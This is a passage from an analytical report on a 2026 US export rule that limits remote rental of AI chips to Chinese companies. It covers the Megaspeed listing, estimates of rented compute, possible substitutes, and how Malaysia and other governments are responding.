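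On November 23, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia also announced a search for a chief compliance officer and said a new committee of independent directors would oversee its compliance with export controls.

Hours later, BIS filed the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the official text, notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that diversion had occurred. The companies now need a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that license applications should be denied.

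One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies any diversion, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). The listing changes little for advanced chips, because Apex has a Chinese ultimate parent and already faced a presumption of denial. It matters more for ordinary American products, which Apex could usually buy without a license before.

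The scandal probably affected the chip rule's timing more than its content. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as long-awaited and close to completion, and BIS could hardly have drafted 132 pages of regulations in the four days after Huang resigned. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, nonetheless calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule did help Commerce answer the charge that it had been slow.

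### What the new rule would have changed

Suppose the November rule had been in force when Megaspeed started buying chips, and that Megaspeed had no American parent.

| Conduct | Before November 19, 2026 | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to Megaspeed in Malaysia | No license in practice, unless Megaspeed was a restricted company | License needed because of the destination |
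| Megaspeed rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Generally no license | License needed, unless the use is exempt |
| Megaspeed sells servers to another company within Malaysia | No license in practice, unless the buyer was a restricted company | License needed |
| Someone sends servers from Malaysia to China | License needed | License needed |

The license requirement for Malaysia would have affected new supplies the most. Suppliers could keep shipping between the start of the investigation in 2024 and Nvidia's refusal in June 2025, because BIS had suspicions but no license application to delay. Under the new rule, BIS could have delayed or denied each application without first proving that any earlier server had gone to China.

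The control on renting would also have given investigators a simpler case than diversion, which they can prove only by following servers through several countries with the help of several governments. To prove an unlicensed rental, they would mainly need the contract, the number of chips and evidence that Megaspeed knew who the customer was. But they would still need access to those documents, and Megaspeed might have hidden its customers if renting to them had been illegal.

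The rule would have done less to stop smuggling, since sending the servers to China was already a violation, and an applicant willing to lie in a customs declaration could also lie in a license application. BIS would still have needed an inspector in Malaysia, though it would have had more paperwork to compare with what the inspector found.

Neither the rule nor the listing orders Megaspeed to switch off the chips it already has. If it was renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies before the rule came out, it needs a license by February 17, 2027 to continue, and its Entity List status makes approval unlikely. American replacement parts and software subject to the EAR now require licenses too, so its data centers could become hard to maintain even if it rents only to customers outside China.

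## What the rule can do to Chinese companies' computing power

Megaspeed was one supplier among many. The best available estimates suggest that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equivalent to about one million H100s, or 23 to 36 percent of their total AI computing power. The estimates are rough because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The rule is more likely to stop these rentals from growing than to end them, because growth depends on new shipments of chips.

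### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations by that of an H100, so an Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.3. The measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

The most detailed estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. It adds up four sources:

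| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On ChinaTalk's central figures, rented chips make up 36 percent of the total. The share runs from 25 to 50 percent if the estimate for rented chips varies and the other three sources stay at their central values. To estimate the number of rented chips, ChinaTalk gave each known project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and ran a simulation that drew values at random many times. The biggest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The multiplier is a guess, so the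 true number could lie outside the estimated range.

A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how many chips China's AI services would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment. Changing that assumption by one percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 chips. A demand estimate also can't be used to check how many of the chips are rented.

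King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from press reports of particular deals. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the computing power that leading American AI developers use. Cloud companies could rent the remaining 9 million to anyone, so that figure is a poor measure of Chinese use. King thinks the real figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. That may be too low, because it leaves out any deals that journalists haven't found.

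Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that puts the rented share at 23 percent in 2026 and up to 32 percent by 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives 1 million rented H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If these percentages and chip counts belong to the same forecast, China's total in 2026 is about 4.3 million, well above ChinaTalk's figure. The estimates therefore agree better on the amount rented than on its share. ServerNews published the forecast in October, so it does not account for the new rule.

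### Who rents the chips, and where

About two thirds of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. A few arrangements are public in enough detail to compare with the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP:

| Customer | Provider and location | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A cloud company in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
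| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 30 |
| INF Tech | Indosat, in Jakarta | 2,304 GB200s | 7.7 |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, dates Tencent's $1.2 billion Japanese deal to December 2025. The Indonesian deal became public a year later. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report that Nscale, a British company, has leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. Nscale has a harder problem than the Japanese provider because Indonesia is one of the five listed countries. Unless Nscale can use the exclusion for American companies, it needs a license for any chip it still has to bring into the country, whoever the tenant is.

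ByteDance and Alibaba rent computing power through several companies, but most of these deals have no reliable chip counts. Garcia Herrero links ByteDance to Bridge and DayOne, which together hold 35 percent of the capacity of Southeast Asia's ten largest operators. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor.

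Garcia Herrero also estimates that 32 percent of the working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through owners or tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is more than 45 percent. The four-country share would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These percentages include data centers without AI chips, so they can't be converted into H100-equivalents.

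Chinese companies could also rent computing power in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders.

### How much the rule could remove

ChinaTalk's count of one million is an upper limit on what the rule can affect. It includes some chips in American data centers, which § 744.24 does not cover. Recommender systems are exempt, and they may account for a good part of what ByteDance rents, since TikTok depends on one. ChinaTalk lists the computing needed for recommendations among the unknowns in its demand estimate, so the exempt share is unknown. BIS may also grant some licenses.

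The following cases use ChinaTalk's central figures, except for the last one, which uses the forecasts for 2027:

| Assumption | Computing lost (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| All rentals abroad end | about 1,030,000 | 36 percent |
| All rentals in Southeast Asia end | about 680,000 | 24 percent |
| Half the rentals in Southeast Asia end | about 340,000 | 12 percent |
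| Present rentals continue but do not grow through 2027 | about 1,800,000 of expected growth | 21 percent of the total forecast for 2027 |

The one half in the third case is arbitrary and stands for any mix of exemptions, licenses and evasion that leaves half the computing in place. The last case is the most plausible of the four for 2027, because operators need new chips to expand and BIS's authority is much clearer over new shipments than over services already running. However, BIS could also let some new projects through.

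Existing contracts could continue for years if BIS does not enforce the February 17 deadline. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing power for five to seven years. But the rule does not exempt existing contracts. To stay within the threshold without a license, Tencent's Japanese provider would have to cut its service from 15,000 B200s to 333.

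Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes a November 12 Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that some Chinese companies had asked data centers about reserving capacity to get ahead of the restrictions. A reservation would have helped only if the service started before November 19.

Nvidia had also begun to limit these rentals. On November 9, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a "51% non-Chinese quota". If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 10,000 H200s could still rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times what the rule allows without a license. Nvidia's limits may therefore account for some of the decline in Chinese rentals that researchers measure in 2027.

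### What could replace the rented chips

**Chinese-made chips.** Huawei is the largest Chinese producer, but it makes far too few chips to quickly replace the computing power lost to the rule. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At 8 bits, a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so this is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Even the high figure is about two fifths of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they would presumably have bought Huawei's chips without the rule too.

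Individual Chinese chips are also slower. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 are about 55 to 75 percent slower than the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes advanced chips, has limited capacity and must also supply phone and car companies.

**Licensed H200s.** King mentions a reported limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese customer. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, 14 customers would have to buy their full allowance to replace everything that Chinese companies rent abroad. Licensed H200s could be the fastest substitute if both governments allowed the sales. But the US government can withdraw the licenses, and the Chinese government has reasons to discourage the purchases.

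**Rentals below the threshold** can help a small AI developer but not a company of ByteDance's size. According to Tan, 55 data centers were operating in Malaysia in November. If BIS counts all restricted customers at a site together, and Chinese companies rented 757 H100s at each of the 55, they would have 41,635, about 4 percent of the million. They would need 1,355 unlinked data centers to keep the full million.

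**Data centers in the United States** are the largest substitute that the rule leaves open, since § 744.24 does not apply to them. It is uncertain whether the Trump administration wants Chinese companies to use them. In one of two scenarios that Rhodium Group examined in December, the President makes a deal that channels Chinese rentals through the large American cloud companies. American officials could monitor Chinese customers more easily in the United States than in Johor, which might keep those customers away.

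### Does the rule help Chinese chipmakers?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, and others argue that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance. According to Rhodium Group, they think it is better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American computing and earn money from them. A company that can't rent Nvidia chips has more reason to pay for Huawei chips and adapt its software to them.

Supporters of controls answer that the next few years matter more than China's eventual independence. Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's press release that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Rhodium summarizes a more specific argument from the AI company Anthropic and others, who expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors and think that the country ahead when this happens could gain a decisive lead. They also want American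 developers to be able to slow down for safety, which they consider viable only if China slows down too.

Some evidence supports Huang's side. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power inside China within about a year, because Nvidia's official exports paused after the United States tightened controls on the H20. But Huawei's share would have risen even if it had made no extra chips. Production now limits Huawei, and more customers do not give it more memory or more room in SMIC's factories. Over several years, however, extra revenue could help it overcome those limits.

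Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough test. They compare the AI computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including rentals. In 2030, the American total would be this many times as large:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A deal that allows rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
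| Strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, and no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both the slow-growth and fast-growth columns. But Huang argues that strict enforcement itself moves China from slow growth to fast. If so, the fair comparison is between a deal with slow growth and strict enforcement with fast growth, and the American lead is 5 times in both cases. On these numbers, the worst result of strict enforcement is that the United States has no larger lead in 2030 and loses the revenue. It would still be further ahead in the meantime, because Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double its lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12.

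The November rule alone would have a smaller effect than this, since Rhodium's strict scenario also includes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licenses. The objection that the rule drives customers to Chinese suppliers is weak for the next two years, because those suppliers have little to sell, but it is much stronger for 2030 and after.

### Does the rule burden business more than it limits training?

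The other main objection is that the rule hurts lawful companies but does little to stop Chinese companies from training models. On November 25, Bloomberg reported that banks and funds had responded quickly by slowing or pausing financing for data centers that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report, which names four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion. Bridge was seeking the largest, $6.6 billion for Malaysian data centers whose users include ByteDance. Nobody had reported a canceled deal by November 29, but Singapore bankers expected delays of six to twelve months for loans that finance AI chips.

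Banks worry partly because they can't easily check the tenants. According to Faisal, the rule presumes that an exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data center will not or cannot disclose who owns it. A borrower with one secretive owner could therefore lose its chip supply and the income that repays the loan. Citigroup and JPMorgan wrote a clause into the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for obeying US export controls, and a breach could put the loan in default. S&P Global Ratings thought lenders would stay cautious even if BIS reversed the rule.

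*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data center project who said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and it is higher than Garcia Herrero's main estimate of the China-linked share, though new projects could well depend more on Chinese tenants than existing ones. Other people in the industry told Mustaffa that data centers with established customers and a wider range of services would suffer less.

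These losses mostly result from the rule working as BIS intended, because the delayed loans are for data centers with Chinese customers. The five-country requirement is harder to defend on those grounds. It makes a Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers apply for a license, while a nearby American competitor needs only a supplier that files reports (monthly, according to Stan). American cloud companies may gain customers as a result, regardless of how the rule affects Chinese companies' AI training.

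The delay in sending data over long distances does not seem to rule out very large training runs on rented chips, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do them for that reason. The chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another, inside the data center, and the customer in China only has to send instructions and collect results. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. China's restrictions on sending users' personal data abroad are a more likely obstacle, but they do not affect training on public text.

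The objection is therefore fair against the five-country requirement but much less so against § 744.24, which targets a large source of training capacity.

### How governments have responded

Malaysia has the most to lose. Mustaffa reports that data centers and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit (S$38.9 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the country's total. The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China. Malaysia therefore has good reason to cooperate with Washington, and it largely has. On November 24, the day after BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, the trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise data centers not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

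That advice covers only seven names, not Chinese tenants in general. Malaysia may go further, as its government is considering a law that would make data centers disclose who operates them and what AI chips they import, according to Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The law would give BIS's inspectors better records. Huxiu also reports that Indonesia has promised to carry out the new requirements and that Singapore is seeking "trusted access" to the chips. Huxiu expects Chinese companies to face higher costs and slower development.

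The Chinese government wants companies to stop relying on American chips, but as Garcia Herrero points out, it also needs enough advanced chips now to keep its AI developers from falling behind. It can put pressure on the United States through its dominance of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

BIS released the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026, the Associated Press reported. The trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10, 2027, and Garcia Herrero thinks the rule's future depends on talks before then. Rhodium Group considers a muddled policy the most likely outcome, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation could keep the administration from fully enforcing its controls. The truce ends nine days before public comments close and more than five weeks before operators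 with existing Chinese customers need their licenses, so the two governments could bargain over the February license deadline before BIS has to enforce it.
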